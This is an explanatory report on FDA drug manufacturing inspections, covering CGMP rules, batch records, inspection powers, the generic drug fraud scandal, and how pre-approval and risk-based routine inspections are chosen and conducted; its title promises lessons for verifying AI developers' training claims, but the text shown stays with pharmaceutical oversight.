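# FDA manufacturing inspections, what they find, and what they teach about checking AI developers' training claims

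## What the FDA inspects and under what powers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the United States agency responsible for the safety and effectiveness of medicines sold in the country. Its inspectors, whom it usually calls "investigators," visit factories in the United States and abroad to watch production, question staff and read records. They check whether a plant makes its medicines as the law requires and as the company told the agency it would. The legal standard is current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), the binding minimum rules for how companies make and test drugs and keep records of that work.

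Manufacturing failures can harm patients. In December 2022 the FDA began investigating an outbreak of antibiotic-resistant infections from contaminated eye drops, and some patients lost their vision or died. According to *Drug Safety* (2024), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, inspectors then found deficiencies at the plant, including staff not following procedures to keep microbes out of the product.

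### Why testing the tablets is not enough

A patient cannot see, smell or feel whether a tablet holds the right dose, and a laboratory can measure the dose only by destroying the tablet. The FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives a typical case in which a manufacturer may test 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million.

That sample is weak evidence by itself. If one tablet in a thousand were bad, or 2,000 in the batch, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about nine times in ten. To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, the plant would have to destroy about 3,000 tablets. The 100 results are good evidence about the other 1,999,900 tablets only if the plant made them all the same way, from the same ingredients, on clean and properly calibrated equipment. So regulators examine how the drug is made as well as the drug itself.

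Congress put this reasoning into law in 1962. Under section 501 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in *Title 21* of the U.S. Code, a drug is "adulterated" if the methods, facilities or controls behind it do not conform to CGMP. Nobody has to find a defective pill. The general part of the regulations, the eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacturing, Processing, Packing, or Holding of Drugs*, is stricter still in its wording: failure to comply with any one of the CGMP regulations makes the drug adulterated. (The eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations.)

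The word "adulterated" covers a very wide range of faults and is a poor guide to whether anyone came to harm. The FDA explains that a drug from a violating plant may still meet its labeled specifications, and the agency usually advises patients to keep taking it because stopping could be more dangerous. The FDA can still ask a court to seize the drugs, or to order the company to stop its violations, without direct evidence of a defect.

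### A tablet plant and its records

Part 211 of title 21 of the federal regulations, the eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals*, sets the detailed rules for finished medicines. Most of it dates from 1978. The rules leave much to the manufacturer, which writes its own procedures, has its quality staff approve them, and must then follow them and justify any departure in writing. An inspector can therefore hold a plant to its own procedures as well as to the regulations. The "current" in CGMP means that the standard changes over time, so equipment that was excellent twenty years ago may no longer be adequate.

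A plant that makes 50-milligram tablets for high blood pressure mixes the active ingredient, the substance that lowers blood pressure, with fillers and binders. Another company may well make the active ingredient at another site. Part 211 applies to finished drugs, such as the tablet, but the Act's definition of a drug includes components, so the 1962 adulteration rule also covers plants that make active ingredients. In 2012 Congress added that CGMP includes managing the risk of raw materials, which makes it harder for the tablet maker to disclaim responsibility for a bad supplier.

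The plant plans a batch of 2 million tablets weighing 200 milligrams each, which takes 400 kilograms of powder, including 100 kilograms of active ingredient. It keeps the drums of active ingredient in quarantine until it has sampled and released them. The plant may accept the supplier's report of analysis for most properties if it periodically checks the supplier's reliability, but it must run at least one identity test itself. One worker weighs out the ingredients and a second verifies the weights, though one person is enough if automated equipment does the weighing. Machines blend the powder and press it into tablets. During the run, staff take samples and check properties such as whether the tablets vary in weight and how quickly they dissolve.

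At the end the plant calculates its yield. If 400 kilograms of powder should make 2 million tablets and 1.94 million come off the line, the yield is 97 percent. A count of 2.1 million would mean that a figure is wrong or that someone added material without recording it, because that much powder cannot make so many tablets of the right weight. The plant sets limits for yield in advance and must investigate any unexplained result above or below them.

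All of this goes into the batch record, the step-by-step account of how the plant made and checked one batch. The regulation on *Batch production and control records* requires it to contain dates, the individual machines used, the lots of each ingredient, weights, test results, yields and specimens of the labels. It must also identify who performed each significant step and who supervised or checked it. Staff have to document production steps as they perform them, so filling in the record later from memory breaks the rule even if every number is right.

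Before the batch can leave the plant, the laboratory tests it against its specification, which is a written list of the properties the drug must have and the limits for each. The specification for this tablet might require between 95 and 105 percent of the labeled 50 milligrams. A measurement of 93 percent would be an out-of-specification result. The plant must investigate such a result thoroughly and extend the investigation to any other batches that may share the problem. It must reject a drug that fails its specification, although it may reprocess the material and test it again.

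The laboratory will probably measure the dose by chromatography, which separates the substances in a mixture. An analyst dissolves the tablets and injects a little of the solution into a stream of liquid, which a pump forces through a narrow tube packed with fine particles. Some substances cling to the particles more than others, so they come out at different times. A detector at the far end records each substance as a peak on a chart, and the area under the peak is proportional to the amount. The analyst also runs a reference solution of known strength. If a reference equal to the full labeled dose gives a peak area of 1,000,000 units and the sample gives 980,000, the tablets contain 98 percent of the labeled dose. A small extra peak may indicate an impurity.

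Software calculates those peak areas, and the result depends partly on where the analyst or the software marks the start and end of each peak. An analyst can also run the test again. Both possibilities make it important that the eCFR requires laboratories to keep "a complete record of all data secured in the course of each test," including charts, and not just the run that passed. A second person must review the original records for accuracy and completeness and sign to confirm the review.

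The plant must keep its batch records for at least a year after the batch expires and let inspectors read and copy them. For most drugs, it must also keep a reserve sample for the same period, generally at least twice the amount needed for all the required tests, so that the drug can still be tested after the rest of the batch has gone. Inspectors depend heavily on these requirements because they cannot watch a batch that was made eight months ago. They can look for discrepancies between the batch record, the equipment log and the ingredient inventory, but this check is weaker because the company under inspection wrote all three.

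### The power to enter

Section 704 of the Act, codified in Title 21 of the U.S. Code, lets FDA officials enter any factory or warehouse that makes or holds drugs for interstate commerce. When they arrive, they must show credentials and give a written notice to whoever is in charge, but the Act does not require the agency to announce drug inspections in advance. Inspections must take place at reasonable times and "within reasonable limits and in a reasonable manner."

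In a plant that makes human medicines, inspectors may examine everything that bears on whether its drugs break the law, including records, files, processes and controls. Congress excluded financial and pricing data, most sales and personnel data, and some research data from this power. Inspectors may still see shipment data, which show what left the plant and where it went, and the qualifications of technical staff. Both are useful for checking a company's account of itself.

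The FDA can also demand records without a visit. Since 2012 it has been able to make a drug plant send, at the company's expense, anything an inspector could have examined on site. The agency must describe what it wants and explain why. It may rely on those records in place of some inspections, but it can still inspect the plant. In December 2022 Congress spelled out a related power over studies that support applications to market a drug. Companies and their contractors must let the FDA copy study records and access the electronic systems that hold or process them.

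A right of entry does little if a company fares better by refusing inspectors than by admitting them. Refusing entry, or access to required records, is therefore an offense in itself. In 2012 Congress went further and made a drug adulterated if the owner, operator or agent of the plant "delays, denies, or limits an inspection, or refuses to permit entry or inspection." A plant that hides its records thus puts its products in the same legal category as a plant whose records show violations. Because the penalty applies to the drug itself, it probably matters most for foreign plants, whose products have to cross the US border even if their owners may be beyond the practical reach of a US court.

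The FDA describes what it counts as obstruction in *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device Inspection* (2024). Examples include leaving the inspector in a conference room, sending workers home and claiming that the plant is not producing anything, and halting production during the visit. A company also limits an inspection if it deletes columns from a spreadsheet before handing it over, exports a report without all the data fields, or locks a worksheet so that the inspector cannot sort or search it. Blocking photographs or samples can count as well.

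The FDA also lists excuses it may accept, such as records that need translation or a rule that visitors put on protective clothing before entering a sterile area. The guidance is not binding and the Act does not define "reasonable," so whether a slow response counts as an illegal delay is partly a matter of judgment.

### Who takes part, and how a visit ends

The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, the drug center, decides which human-drug plants are priorities for inspection and supplies technical expertise. The Office of Inspections and Investigations, the field office, sends the inspectors and collects the evidence. Older documents call the field office the Office of Regulatory Affairs. Elizabeth Miller, who heads the field office, and Lowell Zeta, a deputy commissioner, describe this division of labor in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*. The field office also covers food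 and other products, and the FDA as a whole carried out more than 17,000 inspections in fiscal 2025.

Every plant that makes finished drugs must have its own quality unit, which the regulations call the quality control unit. It approves or rejects ingredients, procedures and finished batches, and it reviews the production records before a batch ships. In the imagined plant, its staff could stop all 2 million tablets from shipping. The unit in effect inspects the plant every day, though its staff work for the company whose batches they may have to reject. The FDA's visits are partly a check on whether the unit does its job.

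The FDA makes three main kinds of inspection. In a pre-approval inspection, it checks the plant and its data against the company's application before deciding whether to approve a drug. A routine inspection, which the FDA calls a surveillance inspection, is a periodic visit to a plant whose drugs are already on sale. A for-cause inspection follows a specific suspicion, a complaint or an earlier violation.

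At the end of a visit, inspectors who have seen objectionable conditions list them on a Form 483 and give it to the plant's management. They then write an establishment inspection report, a full narrative with copies of the evidence, and the agency uses it to classify the inspection. The FDA's *Pharmaceutical Inspections and Compliance* defines the three possible classifications. "No action indicated" means that the plant's compliance is acceptable. "Voluntary action indicated" means that inspectors found objectionable conditions but the agency will leave the company to correct them. "Official action indicated" means that the plant's compliance is unacceptable.

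### How many plants there are

At the end of September 2025, 8,895 domestic and 4,816 foreign drug establishments held an FDA registration, 13,711 in all, according to the FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* for fiscal 2025. The total overstates the number of places that resemble the imagined tablet plant. More than half of the sites, 7,376, fall into an "other" category that includes medical gas makers, producers of medicated animal feed and blood establishments. Another 4,384 make finished drugs, and 1,951 make only active ingredients. (The FDA counts a site that does both as a finished-drug site.)

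The "other" sites also affect the industry's apparent foreign share. Foreign sites make up 35 percent of the full register. GAO, whose study covered only human drugs regulated by the drug center, put the overseas share at 58 percent in September 2023. India and China together had nearly 40 percent of the foreign sites in early 2024.

The drug center plans routine inspections from a narrower catalog of just over 4,000 plants, which is still more than the inspectors can visit in a year. GAO reports that they made 1,065 drug inspections in fiscal 2023, 621 of them abroad.

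## Pre-approval inspections: comparing the plant with the application

Until the late 1980s, the FDA largely trusted the manufacturing and test data that companies submitted with applications to sell new drugs. Reviewers at headquarters read the paperwork but seldom saw the plants. In 1990, a generic drug official complained that FDA staff "do not go to laboratories or plants as part of their review," according to *OIG Oversight of FDA Activities*, by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department. The FDA created its pre-approval inspection program in response to a scandal in the generic drug industry.

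### The generic drug scandal

A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name drug. Its maker does not have to repeat the original clinical trials but usually has to show bioequivalence, meaning that the body absorbs the copy at about the same rate and to the same extent as the original. Volunteers take both products, and a laboratory measures the drug in their blood. The study can show bioequivalence only if the copy tested is the company's own product.

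The Los Angeles Times' *2nd Generic Drug-Switching Case Reported* describes how Vitarine Pharmaceuticals admitted in 1989 that it had substituted brand-name Dyazide, a blood pressure drug, for its own version. The FDA had also found a 1982 letter in which a testing company, Pharmakinetics, questioned whether another manufacturer, Bolar, had correctly identified its product. Pharmakinetics said Bolar then supplied tablets that looked legitimate. Testing went ahead, and the FDA approved the drug. In Lachman Consultants' *With John Dingell's Departure from Congress Maybe It Is Time to Reflect* (2014), a former FDA generics official recalls that Bolar emptied brand-name capsules into its own capsule shells, so the study compared the brand with itself.

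Some companies corrupted the review as well. Officials at Par Pharmaceuticals admitted bribing FDA chemists to speed up approvals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Seeks Ban on Generic Drugs From 2 Firms*. Over two years, courts convicted and sentenced three generic companies, five company officials, a consultant and five FDA employees on corruption charges. The HHS Office of Inspector General also describes a $10 million fine for a major company that had tested the brand-name drug in place of its own generic. The laboratory that ran the tests paid $200,000. Before FDA inspectors arrived, it replaced the brand-name product with the generic to hide the substitution.

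Inspectors were therefore already visiting some of these sites, but their visits did not always uncover fraud. The Inspector General found that inspectors from the FDA's Denver office had missed fraud at one generic drug company because they lacked the experience and training to ask for the relevant documents. At Par, someone switched a sample during an FDA inspection, possibly to hide a missing ingredient. Representative John Dingell, who was investigating the industry, thought a routine inspection would probably not have uncovered the switch, according to Citeline's *Par's Generic Version of Maxzide Recalled July 24 Due to Sample Switch*.

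*Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991) reports that every applicant caught giving illegal gratuities to FDA staff had also filed fraudulent data. When the agency found fraud or discrepancies in one application, it usually found them in others from the same company. Under the policy, reviewers may postpone scientific review of a suspect company's applications until the agency has assessed whether the data are valid.

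The FDA meanwhile began to check applications against plants routinely. From October 1990 it looked up a plant's inspection record before approving a generic, and sent inspectors if none had visited in the past two years. *FDA Pre-Approval Inspections Result in 62% "Turndown" Rate*, an article in the trade newsletter the Pink Sheet, reported that 62 percent of inspections led field offices to oppose approval. Inspectors found serious CGMP deficiencies on about one visit in three. Six months into the program, the newsletter had reported that field offices opposed 40 percent of all the applications headquarters referred to them. That figure probably includes applications that field offices judged from their files. The FDA also planned to favor hard-to-copy drugs and first-time approvals when choosing which plants to visit, so neither rate describes an average application.

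### Deciding whether to visit

FDA's *Preapproval Inspections* (2026) gives staff the current procedure for new and generic drugs. The agency issued it on June 29, 2026, and it took effect on August 10. By law, the FDA may approve these drugs only if the methods, facilities and controls used to make them are adequate, but it can decide that without visiting the plant. The rule is stricter for biological products, such as proteins grown in living cells. FDA's *Prelicense and Preapproval Inspections of CDER-Regulated Biological Product Manufacturers* (2026) quotes a regulation that allows a license only after inspection of the plants named in the application.

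When an application arrives, the drug center assembles a review team that includes specialists in the active ingredient, the finished product and manufacturing, along with the person who would lead an inspection. The team considers how difficult the drug is to make and whether each plant has shown that it can do this kind of work. It reads earlier inspection reports and looks for recalls, complaints, defect reports and regulatory actions.

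A good record counts for more if the new work resembles the old. If a plant has made ordinary tablets without trouble for ten years and now proposes to make another tablet, inspectors have probably seen most of the relevant equipment and procedures. The same record would be much weaker evidence about a sterile injection. The team also considers whether the submitted data are believable. It may call for a visit just to confirm the data or to check that the plant operates as the application describes.

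If the team cannot settle these questions from what the FDA already knows, it considers whether other evidence could replace a visit. The agency may use its power to demand records, or ask the plant to take part in a voluntary remote interactive evaluation, with live video of the production lines and shared computer screens. The FDA does not treat these remote assessments as inspections in the legal sense. It may also rely on an inspection report from a trusted foreign regulator. The FDA has mutual recognition agreements with the European Union, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, and these extend to reports on plants outside the regulators' own territory, so a European report on an Indian plant may be enough. If the substitute evidence still leaves gaps, the FDA sends inspectors.

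The drug center has 60 calendar days from receiving the application to request a visit or record a recommendation on the plant. It can request a visit later if the review raises a new concern, but that leaves inspectors less time to report. If the field office thinks a visit is unnecessary, it and the center decide together. The FDA may tell the plant in advance, especially if inspectors want to see the drug in production, but it reserves the right to arrive at any point in the review.

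FDA's *Preapproval Inspections* (2022) already had the same objectives and rules on what to cover as the 2026 version, and essentially the same grounds for opposing approval. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA revises compliance guide on pre-approval inspections*, points to a new flow diagram for deciding whether to visit a plant and a new section on alternatives to visiting. The alternatives became important during the COVID-19 pandemic, when, as GAO notes, the FDA paused many inspections, and the 2026 version makes them part of the ordinary procedure.

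Under the 2022 version, the drug center could ask the field office to judge a plant on paper in a "district file review," and the field office would respond with approval, opposition or a decision to inspect. The 2026 version drops this step and leaves file reviews to the drug center. Field staff still sit on the review team, but their office has lost a formal opportunity to call for an inspection.

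### What inspectors cover

The FDA sets four objectives for a pre-approval inspection and divides the first into five parts. Inspectors do not always cover all of them.

| Objective | When inspectors cover it |
|---|---|
| 1a. Readiness: problems during development | Every visit |
| 1b. Readiness: sampling, testing and suppliers | Depending on risk |
| 1c. Readiness: preventing contamination | Depending on risk |
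| 1d. Readiness: batch release, changes, failures and complaints | Depending on risk |
| 1e. Readiness: the proposed process and batch record | Every visit |
| 2. Conformance to the application | Every visit |
| 3. Data integrity audit | Every visit |
| 4. Commitment to quality in development | First visit, then periodically and after major changes |

A company may have made the drug only in small batches when it applies, so inspectors check whether it is ready for commercial manufacturing. A development history with no problems would be hard to believe. For part 1a, inspectors look at what went wrong during development, such as a failed test, a machine that did not stay calibrated or a laboratory method that staff could not use as written. They check that the company investigated these problems and that its changes worked.

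Part 1b covers whether the plant takes representative samples, sets sensible limits and knows its suppliers. Part 1c matters most if the plant has a new building or new equipment, or if the drug is so potent that traces of it could harm patients who take other products. For part 1d, inspectors read the procedures for releasing batches and handling failures, then pick failures and complaints about drugs already on sale and check whether staff followed the procedures.

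Under Part 1e, inspectors check whether the proposed process will work and whether the company has evidence for its settings. If the instructions call for 15 minutes of blending, a study should show why 15 minutes is enough. This begins process validation, the work of showing that a process reliably gives a good product. Companies first design the process through studies, then confirm it in commercial-scale runs, and keep monitoring it after launch. Only the design-stage data must exist when inspectors arrive. The FDA will not oppose approval solely because the commercial-scale runs are incomplete, though the company must finish enough of that work before it ships the drug. The FDA may oppose approval if the company has attempted these runs and failed, particularly if it is not making appropriate changes.

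### Checking one batch against the application

The second objective, conformance to the application, most directly compares what a company said with what it did. Suppose the maker of the imagined 50-milligram blood pressure tablet applies to sell a generic. Its application describes a test batch of 200,000 tablets made from 40 kilograms of powder, including 10 kilograms of active ingredient from a named supplier. Staff blended the powder for 15 minutes and pressed it on a particular machine on March 4. The bioequivalence study used tablets from this batch, so the batch is called the "biobatch." The company plans to make commercial batches of 2 million tablets.

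Inspectors read the manufacturing section of the application before they travel. In the program's first years, the FDA asked companies for an extra copy of certain sections for this purpose. At the plant, inspectors can start with the receiving records for the active ingredient. If the plant had received only 4 kilograms by March 4, it could have made at most 80,000 tablets of the right strength. Either the batch was smaller than the company said, or some of the ingredient came from somewhere else, or the tablets are too weak. If the plant received 25 kilograms, the inspectors look for the other 15 in the inventory or in the records of other batches. An unexplained loss is also suspicious, because the company may have used the ingredient in a failed batch that it never mentioned.

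The equipment log gives a second check. A press that makes 50,000 tablets an hour needs four hours for this batch. If the log shows one hour of use on March 4, or a different drug on the same press that afternoon, the batch record and the log cannot both be right. In the generic drug scandal, according to Lachman Consultants, some records showed several products on one piece of equipment at the same time.

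Inspectors then compare the batch record with the application. The record might show 25 minutes of blending where the application says 15. The difference may be innocent, because companies learn as they move to larger batches, and the FDA tells inspectors not to cite such changes alone as deficiencies. But reviewers judged the drug partly on a study of tablets from the biobatch. If the process for the 2-million-tablet batches differs significantly from the one that made those tablets, the study may no longer support the product patients will take. Inspectors refer significant differences to the drug center.

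Inspectors also watch the production line, if it is running, and compare the type and scale of the equipment with the description on file. If workers must improvise to keep the powder moving, the process may be badly designed. In the laboratory, inspectors compare the test methods in use with those in the application, concentrating on methods that are new, difficult or important to safety. They also read research notebooks, which may describe trials the company left out of the application. Prosecutors charged Bolar's former research director with telling chemists to lie to inspectors about whether such notebooks existed, according to the Pink Sheet's *Bolar's Former R&D Director Finelli Charged with Obstructing FDA Inspection*.

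The FDA warns that a company may have used a "shadow factory," a subcontractor that makes the batches without the agency's knowledge. Inspectors consider whether the work looks beyond the plant's abilities and whether its production records show that it made the batches. In the example, they would have reason for suspicion if the plant had no press that could stamp the tablet's logo, or if its shipping records showed finished tablets coming in. If the reserve samples differ in color, shape or embossing from the tablets in the bioequivalence study, the study may have used another product. FDA laboratories can also analyze samples to authenticate the generic and the brand-name drug, but inspectors collect these samples only on assignment or for cause, and with approval.

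The plant wrote most of these records, but the comparison is still useful because faking a batch also requires consistent receipts, inventories, machine logs and shipping papers, and suppliers and carriers hold matching records for some of these. A careful company could still do this, but it would have to know in advance which records the inspectors would request or make the whole set consistent.

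### The data audit and the quality of development

For the third objective, inspectors trace figures in the application back to the original measurements. They check only some sets of data, chosen for their importance or at random. The FDA suggests checking results on stability, how fast the tablets dissolve, variation between tablets, and impurities in the active ingredient.

The FDA distinguishes two properties of a sound record. Factual integrity means that the original record exists and contains the reported number. If a company reports that a sample contained 98 percent of the labeled dose, there should be a chart whose peak area gives that figure. Contextual integrity means that the surrounding records also support the number. The full sequence of laboratory runs should not show that the same sample measured 93 percent an hour earlier. A company can report a real measurement and still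 mislead the agency if that measurement is the only good one of five.

Inspectors look for discarded results, backdated tests, batches left out of stability studies and results taken from other batches. The techniques they use to detect false data can also be used in other kinds of inspection. If they see a pattern, they consider extending the visit to drugs the plant already sells. Similar problems there would cast doubt on everything the plant makes, and the field office may then recommend that the agency invoke its fraud policy, now called the Application Integrity Policy.

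The fourth objective is to assess the company's commitment to quality in development. Inspectors ask whether senior managers take an active part, whether the right departments worked on the drug and whether the company looked for risks in its process. They cannot list a weakness here on a Form 483 unless they can link it to a CGMP violation. The answers rarely decide whether the current drug is approved. The FDA mostly uses them to spot trends and to help decide whether the company's future applications need an inspection.

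### Approve or withhold

The lead inspector reports any concerns within two business days of the end of the visit. Within 20 business days, the program manager recommends, based only on the plant, that the agency approve the application or withhold approval. Manufacturing specialists at the drug center review the findings and the company's reply and make the final recommendation on the plant.

Grounds for withholding approval include misrepresented data, unreported test failures, a process that differs significantly between the biobatch and other test batches, and a plant that lacks the capacity to make the drug or does not do the work the application assigns to it. Delaying or refusing the inspection is also grounds. Inspectors do not need to prove an intent to deceive, so a company that cannot show how it made its biobatch may have approval withheld whether it lied or kept bad records.

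The company mainly loses time. If its corrections arrive too late to be assessed before the decision date, the drug center may leave them to the next review cycle, and it may want another inspection first. If the imagined tablet would bring in $3 million a month, a ten-month delay would cost the company $30 million in sales. It might never recover some of that if a competitor's generic reached pharmacies first. The applicant may not own the plant at fault, since companies often hire others to make their drugs.

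A withhold recommendation does not usually lead to a warning letter if the plant sells nothing in the United States. A letter is hardly needed, because the drug cannot go on sale until the FDA is satisfied, which gives the company a strong reason to answer questions and fix problems quickly. Once a drug is on the market, the company can keep selling it unless the FDA acts, and the agency has to weigh any action against the risk of a shortage. The FDA probably gets the most leverage for the least effort from pre-approval inspections.

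### Skipping the visit

The FDA made 156 inspections in fiscal 2025 to support decisions on applications for drugs and biological products. Of these, 53 were in the United States, 36 in China and 35 in India. The number seems to have fallen a lot since 2013, when the agency made 243 pre-approval inspections for generic drugs alone, according to FDAnews' *OIG*. *FDA Substantially Increasing Its Inspections*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, puts the 2013 figure at 271. These counts may not match the 2025 definition exactly, and one visit can cover several applications. Even so, the FDA probably now decides many more applications without visiting the plant.

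There is a good case for this, because inspectors are scarce and visiting a plant the agency knows well takes time they could spend at one nobody has seen. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Has Made Progress on Oversight and Inspections of Manufacturers* reports that the FDA increased its generic pre-approval inspections by 60 percent between 2011 and 2013 but still did not make all the visits its reviewers had requested. FDAnews reports that 24 percent of the inspections requested in 2011 had not taken place by the end of 2013, and that all of these were overseas. If the agency insists on more visits than it can make, some applications will be delayed for reasons unrelated to their risk.

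Most visits also turn up nothing serious. According to RAPS, about half of the plants inspected from 2011 to 2013 passed, and only 6 to 7 percent had to take action. That is far below the turndown rates of 1990, although the measures differ. Visits can come late. *FDA PreCheck and the Geography of Regulatory Trust*, an essay on a manufacturing-quality blog, criticizes pre-approval inspection as an "eleventh-hour" audit of a plant the company has already built, weeks before the decision date.

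The argument on the other side is that a good history is much weaker evidence for the data in a new application than for how the plant is run. It is reasonable evidence that a plant keeps its equipment clean, trains its staff and investigates complaints, because those habits carry over from one drug to the next. But a company could run an orderly plant and still fill its capsules with someone else's drug for one study. Conformance and data integrity are the two inspection objectives that depend most on the particular application. The FDA requires inspectors to cover both on every visit, but that doesn't help with applications that never get one.

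A company's inspection history may also be wrong. Inspectors from Denver visited a fraudulent company and missed the fraud, and the agency later missed false data at Able Laboratories and AveXis until insiders came forward. Each clean report makes the next visit less likely, so a problem that inspectors miss early on can go undetected for years.

Records requests only partly fill the gap, because the company has time to prepare what it sends. The former official at Lachman Consultants remembers generic companies faxing stability data within hours of a request, so fast that FDA staff wondered where the figures came from. The same list of abuses includes secret manufacturing rooms behind false walls, which nobody would have found by asking for documents.

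Skipping a visit seems defensible for a familiar kind of drug at a plant with recent and thorough inspections, but hard to defend if the last inspectors never audited the laboratory's data. The FDA learns little about its mistakes, however, because it gets no findings from plants it does not visit. It could inspect a small random sample of the plants it would otherwise skip to learn roughly how often plants with good records have problems.

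## Routine and for-cause inspections: choosing plants and examining their systems

A plant may make the same drug for decades after the FDA approves it. Staff leave, machines wear out and suppliers change, so a pre-approval inspection gradually becomes poor evidence about the tablets the plant makes now. The FDA uses routine inspections to keep its information current. Inspectors concentrate on controls that apply to everything the plant makes.

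Until 2012, the law required the FDA to inspect domestic drug plants every two years but set no comparable rule for foreign plants, according to *Drug Manufacturing Inspections* (2017), the FDA's instructions to staff for these visits. Congress then replaced the two-year rule with a "risk-based schedule" for plants everywhere. The FDA can now spend less time on low-risk plants at home and more on high-risk plants abroad, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a deadline. By law, the FDA must consider whether it has inspected a plant in the last four years, but it does not have to visit within that time.

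### How the FDA ranks plants

The drug center (CDER) ranks plants with a site selection model, which it has used in some form since fiscal 2005. FDA's *Understanding CDER's Risk-Based Site Selection Model* (2023) sets out the factors, which include the kind of work a plant does, how long ago it last had a routine inspection, and its record with the FDA and with trusted foreign regulators. Since a change in the law in December 2022, the record of other plants in the same country or region has also counted.

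The FDA also considers how many patients are exposed to a plant's drugs, whether the drugs must be sterile, how patients take them, and how small the gap is between a dose that works and a dose that harms. It looks for warning signs such as recalls and reports of defects or side effects.

A plant that makes a sterile injection for emergencies would probably score higher than the imagined tablet plant on most product factors. The tablet plant could still outrank it if inspectors had not visited the tablet plant for six years, the company had recalled two batches and millions of patients took the drug. The FDA aims to inspect plants with the same score equally often, whether they make brand-name drugs, generics or over-the-counter products.

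A plant that has never had a routine inspection goes on the list whatever its score. Plants whose last inspection ended in "official action indicated" come off the list, because the FDA decides when to return to them as part of its enforcement work. Foreign plants on import alert also come off. An import alert lets border staff detain a plant's products without examining them. The field office can also ask to remove a plant, for example because the company says it no longer makes drugs for the US market. The drug center has to confirm that claim first, which makes it harder for a company to avoid an inspection by lying about what it makes.

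The FDA leaves makers of inactive ingredients out of the ranking, though it may inspect them when it thinks this is necessary. In the imagined tablet, fillers and binders make up 300 of the 400 kilograms of powder in a batch, so the plants that supply most of the powder get no routine visits under this system. The FDA depends on the tablet maker to check those suppliers.

Many of the warning signs come from the companies themselves, including field alert reports, in which a company tells the FDA about a possible defect in a drug it has already shipped. A company that investigates and reports its failures may look riskier than one that hides them. The kind of drug, the number of patients and the time since the last visit do not depend on the company's honesty, and the FDA also hears from patients, doctors and pharmacists. So a dishonest plant should still get a visit eventually, but little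 in its score would distinguish it from an honest plant that makes the same kind of drug.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the model works. The FDA reviews the weights of the factors every year, but its description of the model does not give them, so nobody else can reproduce a plant's score. Academic experts reviewed the model at its last major revision, and the agency tests statistically whether the risk factors are associated with certain outcomes. If those outcomes are inspection results, the tests are limited because the FDA has recent results only for the plants it chose to visit.

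The FDA has also begun to use artificial intelligence in its operations, particularly inspections, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *Use Of AI In FDA Inspection Activities*. The FDA's description of its model for choosing plants, last updated in August 2025, includes no AI step. It is unclear whether AI now affects which plants inspectors visit.

### How far inspectors get down the list

The number of plants on the year's list depends on how many inspections the field office can make, not on how many plants exceed some level of risk. Suppose inspectors can make 800 routine visits in a year and 150 plants have never had one. Those 150 take priority, which leaves 650 places for plants the FDA has visited before. The plant ranked 651st gets no visit, even if its score is almost the same as the 650th plant's. It should move up the following year, because the time since its last inspection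 is one of the factors.

GAO reports that in fiscal 2019, the FDA had about 4,200 plants in its catalog and made about 1,700 inspections. That averages one inspection per plant every two and a half years. In fiscal 2023, when it had fewer experienced inspectors, the FDA had just over 4,000 plants in its catalog and made 1,065 inspections. The average gap had grown to nearly four years.

The real gap between routine visits is probably longer than this average, because GAO's totals cover drug inspections in general, not just routine ones, and some plants have more than one inspection in a year. The ranking is also meant to send inspectors to some plants much more often than others, so a low-risk plant could easily wait six or eight years.

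In 2023, the FDA conducted 58 percent of its inspections abroad. The same share of registered plants was overseas, so foreign plants as a group were inspected in proportion to their number.

The FDA reports 3,732 inspections in fiscal 2025, of which 3,377 were routine and 355 for-cause. That total includes medical device inspections, and more than 29,000 device establishments were registered that year. Dividing it by the 4,000 drug plants would therefore wrongly suggest that inspectors reached nearly all of them in a year. GAO's count for 2023 is older but a much safer basis for estimating how often the FDA visits drug plants.

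In fiscal 2025 the FDA also recognized 392 routine drug inspections by foreign regulators, a large number compared with the 1,065 its own staff made two years earlier. The annual report attributes 368 to the European Union, 24 to the United Kingdom and none to India or China. So far the agreements seem to have helped mainly with plants in Europe, but that still frees FDA inspectors to travel elsewhere.

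More staff would also help. *FDA official* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency had 200 inspectors for human and animal drugs in March and planned to hire 45 more, particularly for foreign sites. If each new inspector did as much as a current one, drug inspections would rise by a little over a fifth but remain below their 2019 level.

In 2026 the agency began piloting shorter, one-day assessments in several of its programs, including medical products. According to FDA (2026), staff choose the sites by risk and use the results to improve future targeting, for instance when a site's work differs from what it registered. This seems a sensible use of a day, since an inspector can quickly establish that a supposed packaging site is making tablets but is unlikely to have time to trace several batches through the plant's records.

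The drug center and the field office have also agreed on a new framework for coordinating inspections, as RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports. The framework took effect on October 21, 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *FDA Pilot Program for One Day Inspectional Assessments*.

### The six systems

A large plant may make dozens of drugs. Inspectors cannot examine every step in making each one, so the FDA divides a plant's work into six systems.

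| System | What it includes | What inspectors might check at the tablet plant |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | The quality unit's reviews and approvals, complaints, failures, changes | Whether staff investigated complaints about chipped tablets |
| Facilities and equipment | Buildings, air handling, cleaning, calibration, maintenance | Whether workers cleaned the press between two drugs |
| Materials | Ingredients, containers, water, storage, distribution | Whether the active ingredient stayed in quarantine until its release |
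| Production | Making batches, testing during the run, process validation | Whether workers filled in the batch record as they went |
| Packaging and labeling | Label storage and issue, packaging lines, expiration dates | Whether the labels used and left over add up to the number issued |
| Laboratory | Test methods, instruments, reference standards, stability tests | Whether the chromatography equipment passed its checks |

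The approach assumes that a plant handles all its drugs the same way. If staff receive, sample and store ingredients properly for three drugs, they probably do so for the other twenty, because they use the same warehouse and procedures. The FDA therefore lets inspectors apply their findings on a system to all the products that use it.

The FDA considers a plant "out of control" if any one of its systems is out of control, so a serious failure in the laboratory is enough to condemn a plant with an excellent warehouse. An excellent warehouse, however, is very little evidence that the laboratory is sound. Even so, the FDA classifies the whole plant when inspectors have covered only some of its systems.

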